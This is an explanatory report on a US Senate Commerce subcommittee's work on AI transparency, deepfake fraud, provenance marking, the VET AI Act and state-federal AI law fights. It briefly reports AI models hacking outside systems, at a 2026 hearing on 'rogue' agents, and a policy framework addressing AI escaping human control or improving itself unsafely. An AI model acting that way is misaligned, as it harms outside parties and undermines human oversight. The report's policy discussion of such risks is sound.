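# The US Senate Commerce subcommittee on consumer protection and its work on AI, deepfakes and children's online safety

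## What is the subcommittee, and what power does it have?

The Subcommittee on Consumer Protection, Technology, and Data Privacy is one of six subcommittees of the US Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Its members hold hearings on how businesses treat their customers, unsafe products and the use of personal data. Since 2021 they have also heard testimony on social media and children, the transparency of artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-enabled fraud. The subcommittee took its present name in February 2025. From 2021 to 2024 it was called the Subcommittee on Consumer Protection, Product Safety, and Data Security, and in 2019–20 the Subcommittee on Manufacturing, Trade, and Consumer Protection. Some earlier names also included insurance and automotive safety.

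The Senate, the upper chamber of Congress, divides its work by subject among standing committees. Its rules assign the Commerce Committee nineteen subjects, including interstate commerce, communications, "standards and measurement" and the regulation of consumer products and services other than credit, financial services and housing. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, said it covers "forty percent of the economy" in the committee's *Cruz, Cantwell Announce Commerce Subcommittee Rosters for 119th Congress*. (A Congress lasts two years; the 119th covers 2025 and 2026.) The committee delegates consumer protection, product safety and liability, data privacy and security, and sports to its consumer protection subcommittee. The subcommittee also oversees the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission.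 Its senators can question and publicly criticize the agencies' officials and ask them for documents, but cannot give the agencies orders.

The leaders of the full committee redraw the subcommittees at the start of each Congress. In 2025 they cut the number from seven to six, according to *Senate Commerce (Finally) Assigns Subcommittees for New Congress* in Eno Transportation Weekly. They eliminated the one that dealt with tourism, probably because the Nevada Democrat who had wanted it was no longer in the majority, in the newsletter's view. The chair of a subcommittee comes from the majority party, and the senior member from the minority is the ranking member. The two often trade places when control of the Senate changes, as Marsha Blackburn and John Hickenlooper did in 2025.

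| Years | Chair | Ranking member |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | Jerry Moran (Republican, Kansas) | Richard Blumenthal (Democrat, Connecticut) |
| 2021–22 | Richard Blumenthal (Democrat, Connecticut) | Marsha Blackburn (Republican, Tennessee) |
| 2023–24 | John Hickenlooper (Democrat, Colorado) | Marsha Blackburn (Republican, Tennessee) |
| 2025–26 | Marsha Blackburn (Republican, Tennessee) | John Hickenlooper (Democrat, Colorado) |

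In 2025–26 the subcommittee had eight Republicans and seven Democrats, a little over half of the full committee's 28 senators. Cruz and Maria Cantwell of Washington, the full committee's ranking member, also sat on it because of their positions.

### Hearings, markups and the path of a bill

A hearing is a public meeting at which senators take testimony, and it does not end in a vote. Senate rules allow both committees and subcommittees to hold hearings (Congressional Research Service, *Senate Committee Rules in the 115th Congress*). The chair picks the subject and the date and presides. Witnesses usually submit a written statement beforehand and give a shorter spoken one of about five minutes, and then the senators take turns questioning them. Most witnesses are invited. Senate rules also provide for subpoenas, which compel attendance, but hearings on broad policy questions seldom involve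 them.

The Government Publishing Office prints the official record of hearings. *The Need to Protect Americans’ Privacy and the AI Accelerant* (2025), the record of a full committee hearing on July 11, 2024, contains the usual opening statements by senators, spoken testimony, prepared statements by witnesses and transcript of the questioning. An appendix holds a statement from an outside group, the Center for AI Policy, and the witnesses' answers to questions for the record, which senators send in writing after a hearing. Raphael Warnock and Shelley Moore Capito both sent questions, though neither is on the list of senators present that day. The answers can be more specific than anything a witness says aloud, but they are published late, in this case more than a year after the hearing.

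Any senator can introduce a bill, which the Senate then refers to the committee in charge of the subject. If the committee's chair wants to advance it, they schedule it for a markup, a meeting at which members amend the bill and vote on sending it to the full Senate. The Senate can pass an unopposed bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. A contested bill usually needs 60 of the 100 senators to end debate before it can come to a vote. The House of Representatives must pass the same text, and then the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. Bills that have not completed this process when a Congress ends lapse, and their sponsors must start again.

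The aviation law of 2024 shows how a bill moves from the committee to the president's desk. The full committee held four hearings in March 2023 to prepare the bill and marked it up in February 2024, with 83 bipartisan amendments. Its leaders then negotiated with the House, which had already passed its own version. The Senate passed the House bill with changes on May 9, the House agreed on May 15, and President Biden signed it the next day. Most bills referred to the committee do not become law. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Legislative Activities Report* (2025), the Senate referred 501 bills to it in 2023–24. The committee sent about 60 back to the full Senate, and seven of those became law as standalone bills. More of the referred bills, close to 60, became law in whole or in part when senators folded them into larger bills.

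The subcommittee's power does not extend to markups. In the same report, the committee listed eleven markups for 2023–24, which it calls executive sessions, all held by the full committee. For the consumer protection subcommittee, it listed five hearings and no markups. It also listed ten bills under the subcommittee's heading as "reported favorably", on subjects from hotel fees to lithium-ion batteries, but the full committee had voted on them. The practice was the same under Republican control. In notices from June to November 2026, the committee announced each markup as a "full committee Executive Session" convened by Cruz, while the subcommittee chairs convened hearings.

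The full committee also handles nominations, including those to the FTC, which falls within the subcommittee's field. Three FTC nominees appeared before the full committee in September 2023. The full committee can also take over oversight. The legislative tracking service TrackBill listed a full committee oversight hearing on the FTC for April 15, 2026.

The subcommittee can only hold hearings and ask questions, though its members can also act as individual senators. Around the time of the subcommittee's March 2024 hearing on safety in athletics, Cantwell, Cruz, Blackburn and Gary Peters wrote to the US Center for SafeSport, which investigates abuse in sports, to ask for figures on how it resolves cases. The center's chief executive testified at the hearing. Members can also introduce bills and vote on them when the full committee meets. A subcommittee chair who wants a law therefore has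 to persuade the chair of the full committee to schedule a markup. A well-publicized hearing may help, but it does not oblige anyone to act.

### The hearings of 2025–26

The chair chooses the hearing topics, so the subcommittee's interest in AI has depended a good deal on who was chair. Two of the five hearings under Hickenlooper in 2023–24 were about AI, one on transparency in September 2023 and one on fraud in November 2024. The other three covered hidden fees, athletics and data security.

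The committee's notices and hearing pages show two hearings under Blackburn in 2025–26, neither about AI. On January 28, 2026, the subcommittee held a hearing titled "Fees Rolled on All Summer Long: Examining the Live Entertainment Industry". The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Blackburn Announces Subcommittee Hearing on Ticket Costs on January 28th* listed the topics as ticket sales practices, fees and the bots that buy tickets before fans can. Blackburn questioned Dan Wall of Live Nation Entertainment, Ticketmaster's parent company, about allegations that Ticketmaster knowingly let scalpers exceed its purchase limits. The musician Robert Ritchie, known as Kid Rock, also testified, according to the committee's *Sen. Blackburn Raises Concerns About Ticket Resales, Consumer Impact*.

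The other hearing, "No Sure Bets: Protecting Sports Integrity in America", took place by the end of May 2026 and dealt with the spread of legal sports betting. In her opening statement, which the committee excerpted in *Consumer Protection Subcommittee Chairman Blackburn Leads Hearing on Protecting Sports Integrity*, Blackburn spoke of match-fixing in professional basketball and baseball and of prediction markets that work much like bookmakers but without state supervision. She also said that over a third of boys aged 11 to 17 admitted to gambling in the past year, and that 60 percent of those who had seen gambling content online said social media algorithms had shown it to them. The remark about algorithms is the closest the published excerpts come to AI.

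The subcommittee may have held other hearings, since the list on its committee web page is incomplete, including the betting hearing but not the ticket hearing. But the notices for the summer of 2026 also suggest that it holds few hearings. Each of the other five Commerce subcommittees announced a hearing between the start of June and the end of July, while this one announced none.

### Federal privacy law

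Data privacy was added to the subcommittee's name in 2025, but the subcommittee was already responsible for it. The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, and the attempts to pass one show that a subcommittee can settle little when the leaders above it disagree.

Hickenlooper's subcommittee held a hearing on data security on May 8, 2024. One theme was data minimization, the principle that companies should collect only the personal data they need. The subcommittee's majority staff also worked with members of both parties and both chambers on a privacy bill that would have put that principle into law and let people defend their rights in court.

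The full committee held the main hearing on privacy on July 11, 2024. Cantwell, then its chair, presided, and Hickenlooper was the sixth senator to speak. Cantwell argued that AI had made a privacy law urgent, and described a Seattle man whose insurance premium rose 21 percent because his car had been reporting his driving habits to data brokers. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, testified that AI makes companies want more data and lets them infer intimate facts from data that looks harmless. Calo said rules covering only obviously sensitive information would therefore miss much of the harm.

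Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican who chaired the corresponding House committee, had proposed the American Privacy Rights Act. Cruz, then the ranking member, told the hearing that he too wanted a single national standard but that "right now this bill is not the solution." He objected that it gave the FTC too much power and that its civil rights provisions would lead to federal control over algorithms and speech. The bill appeared on none of the committee's markup agendas that Congress, and the subcommittee had no power to put it on one.

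In 2025 Blackburn chaired both the Commerce subcommittee and the Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, either of which could claim privacy as its subject. She held her privacy hearing in the Judiciary subcommittee on July 30, 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Protecting the Virtual You* (2026), the record of that hearing, shows that Blackburn called for a national standard to replace a "patchwork" of state laws. Amy Klobuchar, the Judiciary subcommittee's ranking member and a member of the Commerce subcommittee, agreed that the patchwork was a problem but blamed the companies for it. She said many of the businesses now complaining about state laws had lobbied against a federal law years earlier, and that the states had stepped in because Congress had not.

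The next bill, the SECURE Data Act, came from the House, where a Republican working group spent 15 months on it. A subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee held a hearing on the bill on June 3, 2026. By then 22 states had comprehensive privacy laws. The transcript in *House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hosts Hearing* (Hendrix, 2026) shows the two disputes that have divided the parties.

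One dispute is over preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same matter. Kate Goodloe of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said that companies should not have to track "50 moving goalposts." Ashli Watts of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce said that differing state laws could cost $1 trillion, but gave no source for the estimate. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, had warned in his opening statement that the bill would strike down any state law that "relates to" it. Maryland could no longer forbid the sale of sensitive data, Californians would lose the right to have all data brokers delete their information in one step, and no state could respond to new harms from AI. Goodloe testified that 21 of the 22 state laws share the same structure, which makes a common federal law easier to write but also suggests that the state laws differ less than critics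 say. She responded that at least 30 amendments had begun to make the laws diverge.

The other dispute is over private lawsuits. The SECURE Data Act would not let individuals sue companies that break it, and Watts defended this by noting that states had made the same choice in similar laws. Pallone wanted people to be able to pursue legal remedies themselves. He also objected that the bill would cap protections at a weak level, whereas earlier bipartisan bills had tried to exceed the strongest state protections. He did not oppose a national law in principle.

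### Other Senate panels on AI

Other Senate panels have also held hearings on AI. The Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology, then under Blumenthal, heard from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, in May 2023. The full Commerce Committee held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" in 2025. In July 2026 its telecommunications subcommittee examined AI in communications networks, and its science subcommittee examined technical standards and competition with China. On September 30, 2026, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired a hearing on "rogue" AI agents in a Homeland Security subcommittee whose title refers to disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. AI companies had disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems, and Hawley wanted to make developers liable for reckless design. Altman declined an invitation to attend, Roll Call reported in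 *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). One witness, the law professor Paul Ohm, made a consumer protection argument, suggesting that the FTC's existing ban on unfair and deceptive practices could be a basis for holding AI companies to account.

### The elections of November 2026

The midterm elections of November 3, 2026 will change the subcommittee's leadership again. Democrats won the Senate (PBS News, *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races*, 2026) and will hold 56 seats from January 2027. Blackburn was elected governor of Tennessee and Klobuchar governor of Minnesota (Skinner, *Marsha Blackburn Senate exit*, 2026), so both leaders of the 2025 privacy hearing are leaving the Senate. Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming, another Republican on the subcommittee, is retiring.

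Hickenlooper defeated the Republican Mark Baisley to win a second term, the Associated Press reported in *Democrat John Hickenlooper wins reelection to U.S. Senate from Colorado* (2026). As a former chair and the current ranking member, he is the obvious candidate to lead the subcommittee, but Democrats had not announced a choice by early December. *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress* (2026), published by the Senate Democratic Caucus, lists only the party's own leadership posts. Four of the subcommittee's seven Democrats are on the list, including Brian Schatz as whip, the member who rounds up the party's votes.

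A Democratic chair will be able to put AI back on the hearing schedule without anyone's permission. Passing legislation will still be hard, because the Democrats have 56 seats and need at least four Republicans to end debate on a contested bill, and President Trump has promised to veto their agenda. The full committee announced its subcommittee rosters in the second half of February in both 2023 and 2025.

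## What did the September 2023 hearing say about AI transparency, and what followed?

The subcommittee held its first AI hearing under Hickenlooper on September 12, 2023, less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covers two hours of testimony, statements from outside groups and about twenty pages of answers to questions for the record.

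Hickenlooper wanted to help consumers understand what AI can and cannot do, and to increase their trust in it by making it more transparent. In April he and Blackburn had asked technology companies how they were using NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. On the day of the hearing, he and John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, wrote to the White House science office about the need for federal standards to help people identify AI-generated content.

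Blackburn wanted any new rules to leave room for innovation and give China no advantage, and said a federal privacy law should be a first step. Cantwell wanted ideas for legislation, especially on deepfakes. She described a family in Pierce County, Washington, who got a call from a scammer using an AI copy of their daughter's voice to demand $10,000. Cruz opposed new rules in a written statement, arguing that Congress understood so little about AI that it would do more harm than good.

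People at the hearing used the word "transparency" for several different practices:

- Disclosure: telling people that they are dealing with AI, for example when a chatbot answers a customer's question.
- Documentation: describing the data that a company used to train a model, and how well the model works.
- Impact assessment: studying what harm a system could do when it helps make important decisions, and recording what the company did to reduce it.
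- Marking: attaching information to AI-made images, video or sound so that people or software can recognize them later.

### What the four witnesses asked for

Victoria Espinel leads the Business Software Alliance (BSA), whose members include Microsoft, Adobe and IBM. She asked for a law covering companies that develop or deploy AI for high-risk uses, meaning systems that determine whether someone can get housing, a job, credit, education, health care, insurance or access to public places. These companies would have to run a risk management program, carry out annual impact assessments and publicly certify that they had done so.

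Espinel's written testimony gave an example of what an assessment should catch. Hospitals used an algorithm that predicted patients' future needs from their past health care costs. Black patients had historically had less access to care, so their costs were lower, and the algorithm rated them as lower risk than equally sick white patients. Under Espinel's proposal, a company's own staff would do the assessments, and the public would see the certification but not necessarily the findings.

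Ramayya Krishnan, a dean at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted Congress to require every AI model that produces content, open source or not, to mark its output and come with a tool that detects the mark. For high-stakes uses such as health care, recruiting, criminal justice and self-driving cars, he also wanted standardized documentation of the training data, which he compared to a nutrition label. It would state where the data came from, what rights the developer had to use it and how the developer had checked it for bias. An outside auditor could verify the documentation. These systems would also need a performance report before deployment, based on standards that NIST would write.

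Krishnan said federal agencies should have to use NIST's framework and Congress should create a national team to collect reports of AI failures and share solutions. His model for the team was the computer emergency response team that the government set up after the Morris worm, an early piece of malicious software, spread across the internet in 1988.

Sam Gregory runs WITNESS, a human rights organization that helps people make trustworthy video. He asked for a standard way to disclose that AI had made or altered media, with responsibility shared by model developers, the companies that build apps on their models and the platforms that distribute the results. He said the law could require disclosure in certain cases, but people should choose whether to attach provenance information to ordinary photos and video. He also said no system should record personal information by default, because an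 authoritarian government could use it to track people. Gregory wanted mandatory documentation for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build products on.

Rob Strayer of the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group, asked Congress to require the least. He wanted lawmakers to review existing law on fraud, civil rights, product liability and other subjects, and legislate only where they found a gap. He agreed that people should know when they are interacting with AI or when it plays a significant role in a decision, and said the deployer should tell them. But he opposed any rule that would make companies reveal source code or trade secrets.

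### Where they disagreed

The witnesses disagreed least about disclosure, though their written answers differed on how much they wanted. Espinel suggested that a chatbot could identify itself in its first reply, while Gregory wanted regular reminders. Strayer supported notices for generative AI systems that could "materially deceive or influence" a user's decisions. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected in a written statement that a general rule would also cover spellcheckers and search engines, and that people would stop noticing a warning that appeared on nearly everything.

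Espinel and Cruz disagreed about impact assessments. In a question for the record, Cruz compared them to federal environmental reviews, which he said averaged over 600 pages and took four and a half years. Espinel replied that a developer's assessment could be limited to a few topics: the system's intended use, its known limits, the likely risks and what the company had done about them, the type of training data and the test results. Cruz also asked which BSA members supported a legal requirement. Espinel answered that BSA supported one and referred him to its membership list.

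Espinel and Strayer both wanted the law to treat developers and deployers differently, since each knows different things about a system. The developer of a loan-scoring system knows what data trained it, and the bank that buys it knows which customers were turned down. Dividing duties this way works well for a product with one purpose, but a general-purpose model may have no particular use until a customer chooses one. Strayer argued in his written answers that such a model should face high-risk rules only when someone uses it for a high-risk purpose. Krishnan's marking requirement and Gregory's documentation requirement would apply to the model's maker from the start.

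They also disagreed about how much to rely on NIST's framework. Espinel praised it but called it insufficient without a law. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, also called it insufficient. Its analyst Hodan Omaar wrote that technical standards cannot settle questions such as what counts as fair. She imagined two shopping sites, one recommending products by taste alone and the other also by price. Both systems could work without error and still treat poorer customers differently, and no measurement could show which was fairer. Omaar wanted regulators to ask whether a company could check that its system worked as intended and correct any harm, with penalties that depended on intent and negligence.

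### How provenance marking works

Gregory and Krishnan both pointed to a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry-led group that includes WITNESS. The standard attaches a signed history to a file. That history could show, for example, that a photographer took a picture of a flood and an editor later used AI to remove a car from it.

1. The camera saves a record with the photo, stating what device took it and when. It also computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the image.
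2. The camera signs the record and the hash with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature, but only someone with the key can produce it.
3. The editing program adds a new record stating that AI removed part of the picture, computes a new hash and signs both.
4. A website or app checks the signatures and computes the hash again. If everything matches, it can show viewers the photo's history. If not, someone has changed the file without recording it.

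An AI image generator can start the same kind of history, with a first record stating that AI made the picture.

The record can get lost, for example when someone takes a screenshot. An invisible watermark, a pattern in the pixels or sound that software can detect but people do not notice, may survive and lead back to the missing record. Visible labels are easier to understand but easy to crop out. Gregory therefore expected a working system to need signed records combined with watermarks or labels.

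Marking also depends on the cooperation of the people who make and use the tools. In a question for the record, Hickenlooper mentioned a case in which changing one line of open-source code removed image watermarks. Gregory suggested building the marks into the training data or the underlying model, where they would be harder to remove. Krishnan said marking AI-written text was still a challenge.

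Even an intact record shows only how someone made a file, not whether its content is true. Gregory worried that if a state-run television channel used the system and a citizen journalist could not safely do so, viewers would trust the channel more.

When a file has no record, software can instead look for signs of AI in the content itself. In 2023 Gregory called these tools flawed because they often needed an expert to interpret the results and failed on unfamiliar generation methods. He had also seen public use of the tools increase doubts about real footage. Cruz asked Krishnan how often the best tools mistook authentic images for AI-generated ones. Krishnan referred him to four research papers but did not give a figure.

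### The VET AI Act

In a February 2024 speech, Hickenlooper proposed a "Trust, but Verify" framework that included auditing standards for AI and a federal privacy law, according to his office's *Auditors would verify risk management claims of AI companies*. In mid-2024 he and Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican on the full committee, introduced his main AI bill, the Validation and Evaluation for Trustworthy (VET) AI Act, which addressed who should check AI companies' claims. Companies can make claims about how they train their models and manage risks without any independent check, according to *Senator Capito Reintroduces VET AI Bill to Develop New Guidelines for AI*, from Capito's office.

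The full committee approved the bill during that Congress, according to BABL AI's *U.S. Senator Introduces VET AI Act to Establish Independent Verification Framework* (2024), but it did not become law. Hickenlooper and Capito introduced it again on July 31, 2025. The bill tracker PRIA still lists the *VET Artificial Intelligence Act* as "Introduced", the first stage. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

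The text of the U.S. Senate's *VET Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) has six sections. The first two give its title and purposes. Section 3 defines two kinds of "assurance", or checking:

- In internal assurance, a company evaluates its own system, using staff whose reporting lines encourage impartiality and prevent conflicts of interest.
- In external assurance, an unaffiliated outside party does the evaluation. It must be financially independent of the company, share no owners or employees with it, and have expertise in privacy, security and AI risk management.

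Both kinds of evaluators verify claims about a system and look for serious errors or vulnerabilities. Only the definition of external assurance also includes looking for negative effects on society.

Section 4 gives NIST one year to write guidelines for both kinds of assurance, and requires a review at least every two years. The guidelines would cover consumer privacy, harm to individuals, the quality of datasets, companies' internal controls, and documentation and provenance. They would also advise companies on how often to test, what information to give an evaluator and how to disclose the results. NIST would have to let the public comment on a draft, and could not require any particular product or technical solution.

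Sections 5 and 6 deal with the evaluators. Within 90 days after NIST publishes the guidelines, the secretary of commerce would set up an advisory committee of up to 20 people to recommend what qualifications evaluators should have and whether existing accreditation is enough. The secretary would also begin a study of whether the industry has the staff, tools and computing power to do the work. The committee and those conducting the study would each have a year to report. If everyone used all the time allowed, the recommendations would arrive about two and a quarter years after the bill became law.

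Suppose, for example, that a company sells software for screening job applications and claims that the rates at which it wrongly rejects qualified applicants over 40 and under 40 differ by no more than two percentage points. The company hires an outside evaluator and gives it access to the software and the company's own test results. The evaluator runs 1,000 applications from qualified people in each age group, and the software rejects 6 percent of the younger applicants and 11 percent of the older ones. The claim fails because the gap is five points.

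The evaluator also discovers that the company had tested the software only on applications for office jobs, which may explain why the company missed the problem. NIST's guidelines would describe how to document a fix and disclose the result, but the bill would not require the company to do either, or to hire an evaluator at all. If the company kept advertising a claim it knew to be false, the FTC could still act under existing law against deceptive practices.

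The main objection to the bill is that the companies that most need checking are the least likely to volunteer. Senator Capito partly conceded this while defending the bill in *Capito, Hickenlooper Reintroduce Bipartisan Bill to Boost AI Standards, Create Guidelines*, published by her office, where she said the guidelines "will only help the development of systems that choose to adopt them."

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, argued against mandatory audits in a letter to the 2023 hearing. He wrote that companies update some systems weekly or daily, so an audit could be out of date before it was finished, and that there is no accepted measure of the right amount of privacy or safety. Strayer likewise testified that regulations could not work without standards for measuring the risks of models.

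These are good reasons to write the standards first, but not to keep them voluntary forever. NIST's cybersecurity framework began as a voluntary guide, but the federal government has required its agencies to use it since 2017. At the 2023 hearing Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, said he had written an amendment that would require agencies to use NIST's AI framework too.

### State laws and the fight over preemption

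States have moved faster than Congress, and some of their laws resemble what the witnesses asked for. California passed two such laws in 2024. One requires the makers of widely used image, video and audio generators to put hidden marks in their output and offer a free detection tool, much as Krishnan proposed. The other requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data.

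Newer state laws cover the companies that build the most advanced models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements but allows only 72 hours for incident reports, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) in The Paypers. Illinois has gone further by requiring annual independent audits of the largest developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The VET AI Act would leave this kind of outside check voluntary.

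In 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, and Cruz promoted a Senate version that tied the ban to federal broadband money. Blackburn, whose state had passed a law protecting musicians against AI copies of their voices, negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted some laws on child safety and people's likenesses. She then withdrew her support and offered an amendment to remove the ban, with Cantwell as a co-sponsor. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025.

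The dispute continued in December 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, has opposed every federal attempt at preemption since then and argues that neither a president nor an agency can cancel state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

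In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a draft AI bill. It would preempt state laws on AI development for three years and in return require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, GovTech reported in *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group complained that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

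### Cantwell's framework of October 2026

On October 7, 2026, Cantwell proposed mandatory federal rules for frontier AI, the most advanced models (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). Under the plan, NIST would write enforceable standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm, such as by helping to make biological weapons or escaping human control. Developers could not release a model until an independent audit confirmed it met the standards. The plan also covers children's use of AI, support for workers and human oversight of important decisions.

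The framework goes well beyond a bill Cantwell co-sponsored earlier in 2026, under which NIST's AI center would develop voluntary testing standards. The framework would require developers to disclose risks publicly and report safety incidents, including cases of an AI system improving itself unsafely without human instruction. But it has no legislative text and does not settle how the government would enforce it. A committee aide said penalties could be civil or criminal, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

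Thune, now the Senate majority leader, has been working on a separate AI bill without Cantwell. Cruz has said he wants "independent judges" to play a role in AI safety, which suggests some common ground with Cantwell on outside checks. He also wants a federal standard to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws", but he and Cantwell disagreed on that in 2025.

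## What did the November 2024 hearing show about AI fraud, and which deepfake bills became law?

Hickenlooper held the subcommittee's second AI hearing on November 19, 2024, two weeks after Republicans won control of the Senate and about six weeks before his time as chair ended. The official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams* (2025), contains testimony from a scientist who studies deepfakes, a consumer advocate, an executive at a company that sells provenance technology, and the mother of a girl whose classmates had made sexual deepfakes of her. No one from an AI developer, social media platform or phone company testified, though witnesses criticized all three.

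### How deepfakes work, and who can spot them

Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, explained in his written testimony how AI generates images. An early method for making faces uses two competing programs. A generator starts with random pixels, and a discriminator compares the result with a large collection of real faces. The generator keeps revising its picture until the discriminator can no longer distinguish it from the real ones. Newer image generators learn from billions of captioned pictures. In training, the developer gradually adds visual noise to each picture until it is obscured, and the model learns to remove the noise. The model can then turn pure noise into a picture that fits a written description.

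A lip-sync deepfake alters a real person's mouth in a video to match new audio. Scammers use this method to make celebrities appear to endorse investments. A face swap replaces one person's face with another's and is the usual method for sexual deepfakes. Other video deepfakes animate a single photo with someone else's movements. Farid wrote that putting a person into a sexual image once took thousands of pictures of them and now takes one. Cloning a voice takes about 20 seconds of audio.

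People are bad at spotting fake faces and voices. Farid cited a study in which participants did no better than chance at telling real faces from AI-generated ones, and only slightly better after training. In another study, participants mistook an AI voice for the real person's 80 percent of the time. Farid refuses to give the public tips such as counting fingers, because the next generation of tools will fix those flaws and the tips will then give people a false sense of security.

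Software does better, but Farid put its accuracy at 90 to 95 percent "on a good day". When most content is real, even that accuracy can produce more false warnings than correct ones. Suppose a platform checks a million videos, of which 10,000 are fake, with a tool that correctly identifies 95 percent of the fakes and 95 percent of the real videos. It catches 9,500 fakes but also flags 49,500 real videos, so about five of every six warnings are wrong. Detection also tends to come too late, since a social media post has most of its effect within a minute or so.

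Phone calls are even harder to check, because the line degrades the sound and detecting cloned voices would mean listening to the calls. In his answers to questions for the record, Farid said he saw no obvious path to a detection tool good enough for the average consumer. He co-founded GetReal Labs, a company that works on detection, so he had no commercial reason to understate what detection can do.

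Doubt about real recordings can also help liars deny what they said. When a family sued Tesla over a fatal crash, the company's lawyers suggested that a recording of Elon Musk praising the car's self-driving might be a deepfake. The judge rejected the argument, saying it would let famous people avoid responsibility for anything they had said on tape.

### Provenance in use

Farid called provenance marking the only approach that works today at the scale of the internet. Mounir Ibrahim of Truepic, which sells the technology, said credit bureaus such as Equifax and TransUnion already used it to check that businesses buying credit reports were genuine, and insurers used it to check photos submitted with claims. Truepic also provided the certificates for the signed records on images from OpenAI's ChatGPT, and was working with the chipmaker Qualcomm to build marking into phones.

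These customers had a reason to adopt it because fraud was costing them money. Ibrahim said dating, home rental and person-to-person sales sites had lacked the same incentive and had lagged behind. Several large social media platforms had begun to support the C2PA standard, to varying degrees.

Like Gregory in 2023, Ibrahim thought marking should be optional for people's own photos, but he wanted AI generators to mark everything they make. He also thought platforms should pass the information on to viewers. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, went further and supported requiring platforms to do so by law.

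Provenance is weakest against fraud that uses cloned voices. Someone can play a cloned voice through a speaker and record it on a phone that signs its recordings, which gives the fake a valid provenance record. Truepic can often detect a similar trick with pictures, in which someone photographs a screen, but Ibrahim wrote that no reasonably accurate method exists for sound. Truepic therefore marks audio only in closed business systems or when an AI tool creates it.

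### Voice cloning and the cost of fraud

Brookman testified that dozens of Consumer Reports members had described calls from what sounded like a relative in trouble. One member from Massachusetts was fooled by a caller posing as a nephew, despite having spent more than 60 years in law enforcement and intelligence work. A Google search for voice impersonation tools returns several, including paid advertisements, so scammers do not need to build their own. Consumer Reports was evaluating the companies that offer these tools and had found that many did not take basic precautions, such as requiring the speaker to read a statement of consent aloud.

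AI also makes older scams cheaper, including phishing emails, which trick recipients into giving up money or information. Brookman cited research in which the cost of writing a personalized phishing email fell from $4.60 to 12 cents. He and Farid recommended that families agree on a code word for emergencies.

Senators and witnesses cited large loss figures, but most of them covered fraud of every kind:

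| Figure | Source and who cited it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion in 2023 | FTC, cited by Blackburn | All fraud that consumers reported |
| $2.7 billion in 2023 | FTC, cited by Brookman | Reported imposter scams, with or without AI |
| $3.4 billion in 2023 | FBI, cited by Brookman | All reported scams against older Americans |
| $61 billion in a year | FTC, cited by Ben Ray Luján | An estimate of all fraud against older consumers, including unreported losses |
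| $40 billion in 2027 | Deloitte, cited by Cantwell | A forecast of US fraud losses due to generative AI |

Blackburn said AI was driving much of the $1 billion rise in the FTC's total over the previous year. She may be right, but there is no way to tell from the FTC's total, which does not separate fraud that used AI from other fraud. Victims often cannot tell whether a voice was cloned or well acted. Ibrahim said deepfake phishing scams on businesses had reportedly grown by 3,000 percent in a year, but did not give the number of cases.

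Reported losses have since grown. For 2024, the FTC counted $12.5 billion in consumer fraud losses, and the FBI's internet crime center counted $16.6 billion, which also includes crimes against businesses. Neither figure measures AI fraud.

The best evidence at the hearing came from individual cases. A finance worker in Hong Kong paid out $25 million after a video call with a deepfake of the company's chief financial officer. An 82-year-old retiree saw a deepfake of Elon Musk promoting an investment, put in $248, and eventually lost more than $690,000.

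### Who should pay when a general tool is used for fraud?

Fraud is already illegal, with or without AI. Farid and Brookman both said there was too little enforcement. The FTC had 1,292 full-time staff, down from 1,746 in 1979. It cannot fine most companies for a first violation of its general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. In 2021 the Supreme Court took away the power the FTC had most often used to make fraudsters return money. Brookman wanted Congress to give the FTC more staff, the power to impose fines and a way to recover victims' losses.

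Scammers are often anonymous or abroad, so the senators also asked about the companies whose products scammers use. Dan Sullivan, an Alaska Republican, complained that responsibility was spread so widely among toolmakers, platforms and users that nobody feared the consequences.

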